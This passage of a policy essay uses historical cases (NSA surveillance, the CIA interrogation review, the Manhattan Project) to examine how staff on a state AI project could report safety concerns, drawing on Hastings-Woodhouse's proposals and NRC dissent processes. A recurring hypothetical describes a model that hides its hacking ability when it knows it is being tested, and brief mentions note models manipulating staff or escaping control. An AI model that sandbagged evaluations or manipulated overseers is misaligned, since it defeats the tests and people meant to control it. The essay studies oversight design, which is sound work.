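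Government lawyers immediately began looking for another legal basis. On 14 July the chief judge of the secret surveillance court approved the collection under a law on devices that record dialled numbers, and it resumed less than four months after it had stopped. The judge limited what the NSA could collect, but the court later found that the agency had exceeded those limits for years. The NSA ended the programme in 2011. The objectors had brought the collection under a judge's supervision, but the rest of the surveillance stayed largely in place.

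### The CIA inspector general's report

In August 2002, CIA staff at a secret prison in Thailand told headquarters that the interrogation of Abu Zubaydah, a suspected al-Qaeda member, should not go much further. Some of them had been in tears, and two or three seemed likely to ask for transfers. Headquarters told them to continue, and the head of the agency's counterterrorism centre, Jose Rodriguez, told them to keep speculation about legality out of written messages, according to the Senate intelligence committee's 2014 report on the programme.

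The agency's inspector general, John Helgerson, began a review in January 2003 after the agency's head of operations reported unauthorised methods to him and some employees separately told his office that they feared human rights violations. His secret report of 7 May 2004 found that interrogators had waterboarded one prisoner 183 times, using a different technique from the one the agency had described to the Justice Department. Another officer had threatened a prisoner with a handgun and a power drill. Helgerson accepted that the programme had produced useful intelligence but found no evidence that the plots it had uncovered were imminent.

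On 4 June the agency's director, George Tenet, suspended all its "enhanced" interrogation techniques until lawyers and policymakers had reviewed them. The suspension can't be credited to Helgerson alone, because photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq had caused a worldwide scandal five weeks earlier.

The suspension lasted about two months. In July Ashcroft approved every technique except waterboarding for use on Janat Gul, whom an informant had linked to a planned attack. The informant later admitted he had made the story up. In May 2005 new Justice Department opinions approved the techniques in general, including waterboarding, although the CIA is not known to have waterboarded anyone after March 2003. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, opened an unusual inquiry into Helgerson's office. President Obama ended the programme in January 2009.

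### What informed members of Congress can do

Members of Congress can question officials, but they may have to trust the answers. In June 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in the war effort, asked Secretary of War Henry Stimson about an enormous plant in Washington state. Stimson told him it was secret, and Truman agreed to leave it alone. Truman learned after he became president that the plant made plutonium.

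A lawmaker who is briefed on a secret programme can still be poorly placed to challenge it. On 17 July 2003 Vice President Dick Cheney and intelligence officials told four lawmakers about the NSA's surveillance. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, sent Cheney a handwritten letter the same day, saying he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult his staff or a lawyer, so he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, "much less endorse" it. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the intelligence committee's secure rooms. The surveillance continued, and Rockefeller released the letter only after the New York Times exposed the programme in December 2005.

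Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the committee, accused Rockefeller of "feigning helplessness". Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have kept pressing his objection or tried to block money or legislation. But he would have had to do so without telling most of his colleagues why. If managers on a state AI project told a senator that a change of wording explained the gap between the engineer's two test scores, the senator would need an independent expert's help to judge whether that was plausible, and might not be allowed to ask for it.

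Officials can also use a briefing as political cover. On 10 March 2004, hours before the hospital visit, the White House told congressional leaders about the Justice Department's objections. Gonzales later said the leaders had agreed the surveillance should continue. Several of the Democrats present denied it.

Congress can also cut off a secret programme's funding. In December 1975 the Senate voted to end funding for the CIA's secret support of factions in Angola's civil war, and the ban became law in February 1976. In 2003 Congress stopped paying for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search personal records for signs of terrorism, though parts of the research continued under the classified intelligence budget. Both votes followed press reports. Opponents of a programme have more trouble assembling a majority when most members know it only as a line in a secret annex or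 don't know about it at all.

Finally, a member of Congress can use their constitutional immunity to reveal a secret in a speech or committee meeting, as Mike Gravel did with the Pentagon Papers, but their colleagues may still punish them. In 1975 a House committee barred Michael Harrington from its classified files after he had passed on secret testimony about CIA operations in Chile. Each chamber also has a procedure for releasing classified information by vote, even if the president objects. The House intelligence committee first used the House procedure in 2018, to publish a memo criticising the FBI, though President Trump supported that release.

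### Why some objections carried more weight

Comey and Ashcroft could withhold the Justice Department's certification of the surveillance programme, which the White House sought every 45 days. The Chicago scientists had nothing similar to withhold, because they had largely finished their part of the work by July 1945 and the army could drop the bomb without them.

High rank alone gave objectors little leverage. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, sat on the Interim Committee and urged Secretary of War Stimson in June 1945 to warn Japan two or three days before the atomic attack. The plan didn't need Bard's approval, and it went ahead. Oppenheimer's committee of eminent advisers opposed developing the hydrogen bomb but couldn't veto it either.

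A senior official's resignation can also warn the public without revealing a secret. If the deputy attorney general and the director of the FBI had resigned together in an election year, newspapers would have asked why. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944, after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, security officials threatened to arrest him if he discussed his reasons. He told colleagues that he wanted to rejoin his family in Europe, and the work continued without him. A junior engineer who left a state AI project would probably attract as little notice.

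The kind of objection mattered too. Comey said the surveillance was illegal, which meant that officials and companies who continued might later face lawsuits or prosecution. Franck and Szilard said using the bomb would be unwise or wrong, and officials could overrule them without legal risk. An engineer who calls an AI model dangerous is closer to Szilard's position than to Comey's, unless a binding rule requires training to stop after a failed test or staff have the authority to pause it.

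Three cases are too few to prove any of this, and they are not a fair sample, because objections that quietly ended a secret programme, or that officials buried, might still be classified.

### When the government is also the developer

An OpenAI employee who warns the government today is telling someone outside the company. The government may buy OpenAI's products, but it doesn't run the training, so it can investigate without judging its own decisions. On a state project, the inspector general would work inside the agency building the model, and the Justice Department would defend the programme in court. The president who could stop it might have staked the administration's reputation on its success. Szilard's petition to Truman faced a similar problem, because Compton, Nichols and Groves, who passed it up the chain, were all helping to build the bomb.

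The same conflict arose in civilian nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting reactors and making sure they were safe. Public hearings that began in 1972 revealed that some of the commission's own experts doubted whether the emergency cooling systems would work, and that managers had played down their concerns. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave responsibility for reactor safety to a separate regulator.

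A serious counterargument is that a state project would be much easier to stop. A president could halt a single government project with one order, but halting several private companies would require legal authority that Congress had not granted by December 2026, and the president could expect lawsuits. Bush's order of March 2004 ended the bulk collection of internet metadata within a week. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons after an internal review, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. If an engineer's warning convinced the president, a state project could stop faster than private industry.

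But the warning would first have to reach the president through people with reasons to hold it back, and the president would have to be willing to give up the project. Nixon's decision was easier because many of his advisers thought biological weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear ones. Few officials would say that about the world's most capable AI model, especially if they believed China was close behind. Even if a president stopped the project, that president or a later one could restart it.

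People do not always obey an order to destroy what a secret programme has made. In 1975 the CIA's director told the Senate that the agency still had about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, which it should have destroyed under a presidential order of 1970. On an AI project, the equivalent would be a copy of the model's weights, which staff could keep on a few hard drives.

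## Proposals for safe reporting inside a state AI project

Staff on a state AI project might have to send a warning through the managers they were criticising before it reached anyone who could stop the work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes ways to bypass those managers. She asks how to make a single US government project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) less dangerous if it happens, and takes no position on whether it should. She bases her proposals partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

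### The Hastings-Woodhouse design

Some reports would be compulsory, so that they didn't depend on anyone's courage. Technical teams would have to report on their models at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from a set list. They would also have to report each time a model's "effective compute", a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power, grew by a set amount. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's own rules required new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold.

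The reports would go to the project's board, named officials in the executive branch, an internal audit team and a separate team that estimates risk, so a single manager would find it hard to suppress a report. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that has carried urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials since 1959. In its first year, the time it took critical intelligence to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

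These triggers work only if the rules specify the right test. Suppose teams must report any model that completes 20 of the 50 hacking tasks. The hypothetical engineer's model completed 4 when it was told it was being tested and 31 when it wasn't. If the rules count only the first result, nobody has to report the model, and the engineer has to object personally.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants objections to go through a process that must resolve the dispute, because some government dissent channels only inform leaders that someone disagrees. Her model is the "differing professional opinion" process of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors. Three people with relevant expertise, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, review the case. On an AI project, they could come from the internal audit team. An objector who feared punishment could stay anonymous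 by having a surrogate present the case. Objectors could appeal if the panel's answer was inadequate.

A surrogate can hide a name, but in a small compartment managers could probably still guess who had objected.

Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could also halt a training run. They would contact a designated senior colleague, who would carry out the instruction. Senior staff would take turns in this role and avoid the model during their turn, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who asked for the halt might have to justify it to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the board and a senior official would be told within several more hours, and a longer pause would need more senior approval. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the production line can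 pull a cord to stop it.

The engineer might struggle to use this power, because a model that hides its ability in tests is worrying but may not be an imminent danger.

The board would have the most power. Congress would authorise it to stop the project from training a larger model or using a new one internally. Its members would be civilians with technical expertise. At several checkpoints, including before training and before staff used the model in their own research, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe. Work would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. This would help the engineer more than any reporting channel, because managers would have to show that the model was safe, whereas under present law the engineer has to show that it is dangerous.

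Hastings-Woodhouse proposes appointing members of the AI project's board much as the government appoints members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear-weapons plants. The president chooses up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The AI board's decisions would be binding on the project, whereas the Energy Department can reject the nuclear board's recommendations.

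A board with binding power needs members who can refuse the president, and the NRC's recent history is discouraging. President Trump dismissed Chris Hanson, one of its five commissioners, in June 2025. Gardner reported for Reuters that nearly 30 former officials and employees accused Trump of putting politics over safety. The commission's remaining Democrats have since warned that they could be fired too, according to E&E News' *Dem NRC members warn they could be fired over safety decisions*. The law already allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, so the same wording might not protect an AI board.

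### How the nuclear commission's process has worked

The NRC's process is slower and weaker than brief descriptions suggest. Under a directive from the NRC (2023), an employee must normally try informal discussion before filing a written objection, which must concern a position the agency has already adopted. A separate "non-concurrence" process covers drafts. The panel that reviews the objection normally has three members, including one from a list the objector may supply, and its chair usually comes from a different office.

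The panel only advises. The head of the office that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision. The target is 135 business days (27 weeks) for a decision and another 77 (about 15 weeks) for any appeal. On an AI project, a training run could easily finish before a panel reported. Officials can act faster when public safety seems to be at immediate risk. Objectors must carry out any work that follows from the final decision, even if they still disagree with it. Contractors can file an objection but can't appeal.

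*NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026) reported a revision in March, so some of these rules may have changed. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, told the magazine that open debate leads to "a better, more defensible, more technically rigorous decision".

People who used the formal dissent processes often said they were treated badly afterwards. In a survey described in Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), three-quarters reported poor performance reviews after raising objections. Sixty-three per cent felt excluded from work activities, and a quarter said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32 per cent thought the agency had fully considered their views.

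Those figures record what a small group believed. In 2010 the commission's inspector general confirmed that several employees had received lower ratings just after filing an objection, but couldn't show that the objection was the cause. The finding appears in an internal study of reprisal, released with the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). The agency blacked out the study's own figures on dissenters because there were so few dissenters that readers might have identified individuals from the numbers.

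Staff as a whole were more positive, and in 2015, 77 per cent thought it was safe to speak up, compared with 45 per cent in 1998. About 15 per cent said they would not use the formal processes, and most of those feared negative consequences. The study found only about five reports of reprisal in three years and concluded that the data did not prove reprisal was pervasive.

Lochbaum's (2018) headline, *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, overstates the study's findings. But he points out that Renee Pedersen, who wrote the study, had managed the dissent programmes for many years, so her concerns deserve attention. She also writes that employees may not report reprisal because they fear more of it, so five reports are weak evidence that little reprisal was occurring. The problem persisted in June 2025, when former commissioners, managers and staff discussed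 how to improve the process at a workshop described in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025).

Panel members on a state AI project would probably face more pressure than the NRC's reviewers do, because they would be judging a model that their own employer was trying to finish, whereas the NRC judges reactors that other organisations build.

### Changes to the law

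Staff might not use these channels if they could lose their jobs for it. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the Office of Special Counsel considers it "untested" whether current law protects people who use dissent channels. She supports amending both the Whistleblower Protection Act and the contractor law to explicitly protect them.

She also suggests loosening the danger test. Most current laws require only a reasonable belief, but it must be a belief that a "substantial and specific danger" exists. Under a proposal she cites, the engineer would need only a reasonable belief that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The engineer would no longer have to show that harm was probable or imminent, which is almost impossible with a new kind of model. A pessimist could make the same claim about almost any criticism of the project, so Congress might limit the looser test to reports made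 to cleared officials. A mistaken report would then waste the officials' time but wouldn't reveal a secret.

Contractors need explicit legal protection because a person's rights now depend on who pays them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls the position of contractors a central question for AI whistleblower law. Wilson and colleagues would protect independent contractors, subcontractors, unpaid advisers and interns as well as employees. Congress could give everyone who works on a state project the same rights. Congress would also have to repeal the exception for work connected with intelligence agencies, because otherwise a single NSA contract could remove the protection.

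The engineer would also need a lawyer who may lawfully hear the test results. Congress could create a panel of independent lawyers with clearances and let anyone on the project consult one in confidence. The secret surveillance court offers a partial precedent. Since 2015, it has had a list of outside experts, eligible for clearances, whom it can ask for arguments against the government's position. A court should choose the lawyers for an AI panel too. If the project or the president could remove them at will, the panel would have the same weakness Mark Zaid's case exposed.

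Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the project, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, because ordinary inspectors general are unlikely to have enough AI expertise to understand the complaints. The new office would need its own technical staff and direct access to the models and logs. It could then rerun the engineer's test with different wording instead of asking the managers to explain the result. To be independent of the project, it would have to report to Congress as well as to the agency.

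Managers might also intercept a message before it reached an outside office. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers this problem for inspectors who check whether a country is keeping a treaty, and suggests that employees visit a building the inspectors control. If every employee made a visit of the same length, nobody could tell who had reported something. The paper says this may be impractical for companies with around 100,000 employees, but a secret project with a few hundred technical staff could do it.

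*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty article to protect people who report dangerous AI work to the treaty's members. The article would cover reports of banned training, hidden data centres and false declarations. An engineer who sent classified evidence to a foreign body would be committing a serious crime under current American law, so Congress would have to change the law before the treaty could protect them.

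Reaching expert or powerful people does not guarantee that they will act. In 2012 Daniel Davis, an Army lieutenant colonel, publicly accused military leaders of misleading the country about the war in Afghanistan. He also gave classified briefings to members of Congress, but little changed, according to POGO's *Stifling Dissent*.

A deadline for security guidance would prevent the kind of delay that held up the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard. If the director sent no instructions within 14 days, the law could allow the complainant to take the complaint to the intelligence committees' secure rooms, following the committees' own security rules. Under that rule, the complainant in the Gabbard case, who gave notice on 6 June 2025, could have gone to Congress on 20 June. The permission would have to be automatic, because otherwise the director could miss the deadline and keep waiting. The statute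 would also have to specify whether a claim of executive privilege suspends the deadline.

Retaliation cases also need deadlines. Wilson and colleagues describe the case of John Barnett, who reported safety problems at Boeing. Federal investigators spent nearly four years on his retaliation complaint. Wilson and colleagues propose letting an AI whistleblower go to federal court if the Labor Department has not decided the case within 180 days.

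That right would do little against the loss of a clearance, because under *Egan* courts will not review the reasons for it. Congress could authorise them to review those reasons. A 2007 Senate bill that never became law would have let a federal board or a court decide whether officials had taken away a clearance in retaliation. The board or court could not have ordered the president to restore the clearance, but it could have awarded other remedies. Under such a law, the engineer might win compensation and a public finding while the agency kept control of its secrets. The executive branch would probably challenge even such a law as an intrusion on the president's constitutional powers.

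### The case for a public-interest defence

None of these reforms would protect someone who went to a newspaper after every official route had failed. A public-interest defence would let a jury acquit that person if the disclosure did more good than harm. American judges now usually keep such arguments from the jury.

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, proposed a legal defence for national-security leakers in a 2014 article, *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers*. It would cover defendants who reasonably believed that the disclosure exposed a substantial violation of law or substantial "systemic error, incompetence, or malfeasance", tried to limit the harm, and used a channel likely to inform the public. Journalists could use the defence too. Benkler argues that secret organisations tend to repeat and reinforce their mistakes because outsiders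 can't correct them, and that occasional leaks provide that correction. In a state AI project, if managers kept relying on a test they had good reason to distrust, an engineer could call it a systemic error even if nobody had broken a law.

The Tshwane Principles of June 2013 set out more detailed conditions. Twenty-two organisations wrote them after consulting more than 500 experts from over 70 countries, but they don't bind any government. They would protect a public disclosure about certain kinds of wrongdoing, including dangers to public health and safety, if an official body had failed to deal with it in a reasonable time or if the danger was serious and imminent. The person must also have revealed no more than was reasonably necessary and have reasonably believed that the benefit outweighed the harm. Someone who didn't meet these conditions could still raise a public-interest defence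 at trial.

Canada has had a public-interest defence since 2001, in what is now the Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act. It applies to people permanently bound to secrecy, such as intelligence officers. They must show that they meant to expose a crime that an official had committed or was about to commit, and that the public interest in disclosure outweighed the interest in secrecy. Before going public, they must normally have told the head of their department and then an independent review body, and have received no response within a reasonable time. They can skip these steps only if disclosure was necessary to prevent death or grievous injury. The engineer's defence would probably fail, because trusting a bad test is not a crime. Nobody is known to have been acquitted under the Canadian defence.

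The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar balance in *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013). Constantin Bucur worked in the telephone-tapping department of Romania's intelligence service. In 1996 he noticed that the service was listening to journalists and politicians and that its records did not properly justify the taps. He told his superior, who reprimanded him. He then told a member of the parliamentary committee overseeing the service, who advised him to go public. He presented recordings at a press conference, and a Romanian court gave him a suspended two-year sentence.

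The European judges ruled that Romania had violated his freedom of expression. They considered whether he had an effective alternative, how much the information mattered to the public, whether it was authentic, what harm its disclosure did, why he acted and how severe the punishment was. They doubted that the official routes would have worked, and they criticised the Romanian courts for not examining whether the recordings deserved to be secret. The judgment doesn't bind the United States, but it shows that judges can weigh these questions in an intelligence case.

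Britain is subject to the same European court, yet its Official Secrets Act 1989 contains no public-interest defence. A member of the intelligence services commits an offence by disclosing any information about their work without authority, even if the disclosure does no damage. David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, argued that he had acted in the public interest when he gave documents to a newspaper. In 2002 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that the act didn't allow this defence and that the ban was compatible with free expression. The judges reasoned that Shayler could have taken his concerns to officials, asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court.

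That reasoning depends on the official routes working. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the British government on legal reform, recommended a public-interest defence and an independent commissioner to receive complaints. Parliament passed a new National Security Act in 2023 without adding the defence. However, the maximum sentence for most disclosures under the 1989 act is two years, which is lighter than the penalties under the Espionage Act.

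In 2020 Tulsi Gabbard, then a Democratic congresswoman, introduced a bill to let people charged under the Espionage Act argue that they had acted in the public interest. It did not pass. Under the bill, an engineer would still have had to go through an arrest, the loss of a career and an expensive trial before learning whether a jury accepted that argument.

### Objections and replies

A foreign spy could pose as a worried engineer. Filing a protected report would give the spy little new information, because such reports go only to cleared people. But security officers might then hesitate to suspend the spy's clearance, because it would look like reprisal. The best answer is to let an agency cut off the person's access immediately but keep paying them while an independent reviewer examines its reasons. An honest engineer could also lose access this way, during the weeks when their knowledge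 mattered most, so the reviewer would have to work quickly and someone else would have to take up the warning.

Letting staff halt training creates a different risk, because a saboteur could keep raising false alarms. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this risk and relies on the rule that a pause longer than an hour needs senior approval. If someone stopped training for an hour every day, the project would lose about 4 per cent of its training time, and colleagues would soon notice who was responsible. In a more cautious version she describes, staff could only request a pause, and the compliance or risk team would have to answer quickly. This would protect better against sabotage but might be too slow if a model was already escaping control. A false alarm during an international crisis could also do far more harm than the loss of an hour's training, so a fixed limit doesn't remove the danger completely.

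Leaks to rivals are a more serious objection, especially to a public-interest defence. Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad whistleblower law could let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors. A leaked secret can't be recovered even if a court acquits the leaker, and a sincere person may not know which details a rival needs. Congress could exclude model weights, training methods and working attacks from the defence, however good the motive. Wilson and colleagues point out that a safety test result may reveal no trade secret, and that a whistleblower who needs secret evidence can show it only to the authorities. Better official routes could also reduce leaks, since, according to the NRC's study, employees who are afraid to speak inside an agency may go to Congress, interest groups or the media.

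The democratic objection is harder to answer. Voters elect a president and Congress, not engineers, to decide which risks the country should take. Thousands of people may hold clearances on a large project, and if each could publish whatever they thought important, the least cautious of them would in practice decide what stayed secret. That person might also have seen only one compartment's results and misunderstood them.

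Benkler's defence leaves the final judgment on the leaker to a jury, and a disclosure does not itself change policy. After Snowden's leaks, elected officials ended the bulk collection of telephone records but kept PRISM. On this view, a leak can give power back to voters and to the many members of Congress who knew nothing about a programme. This argument is convincing when managers have hidden a failed test from the committees that oversee them. It is much weaker when those committees have seen the result and accepted the risk, or when publication would help a rival build the same model.
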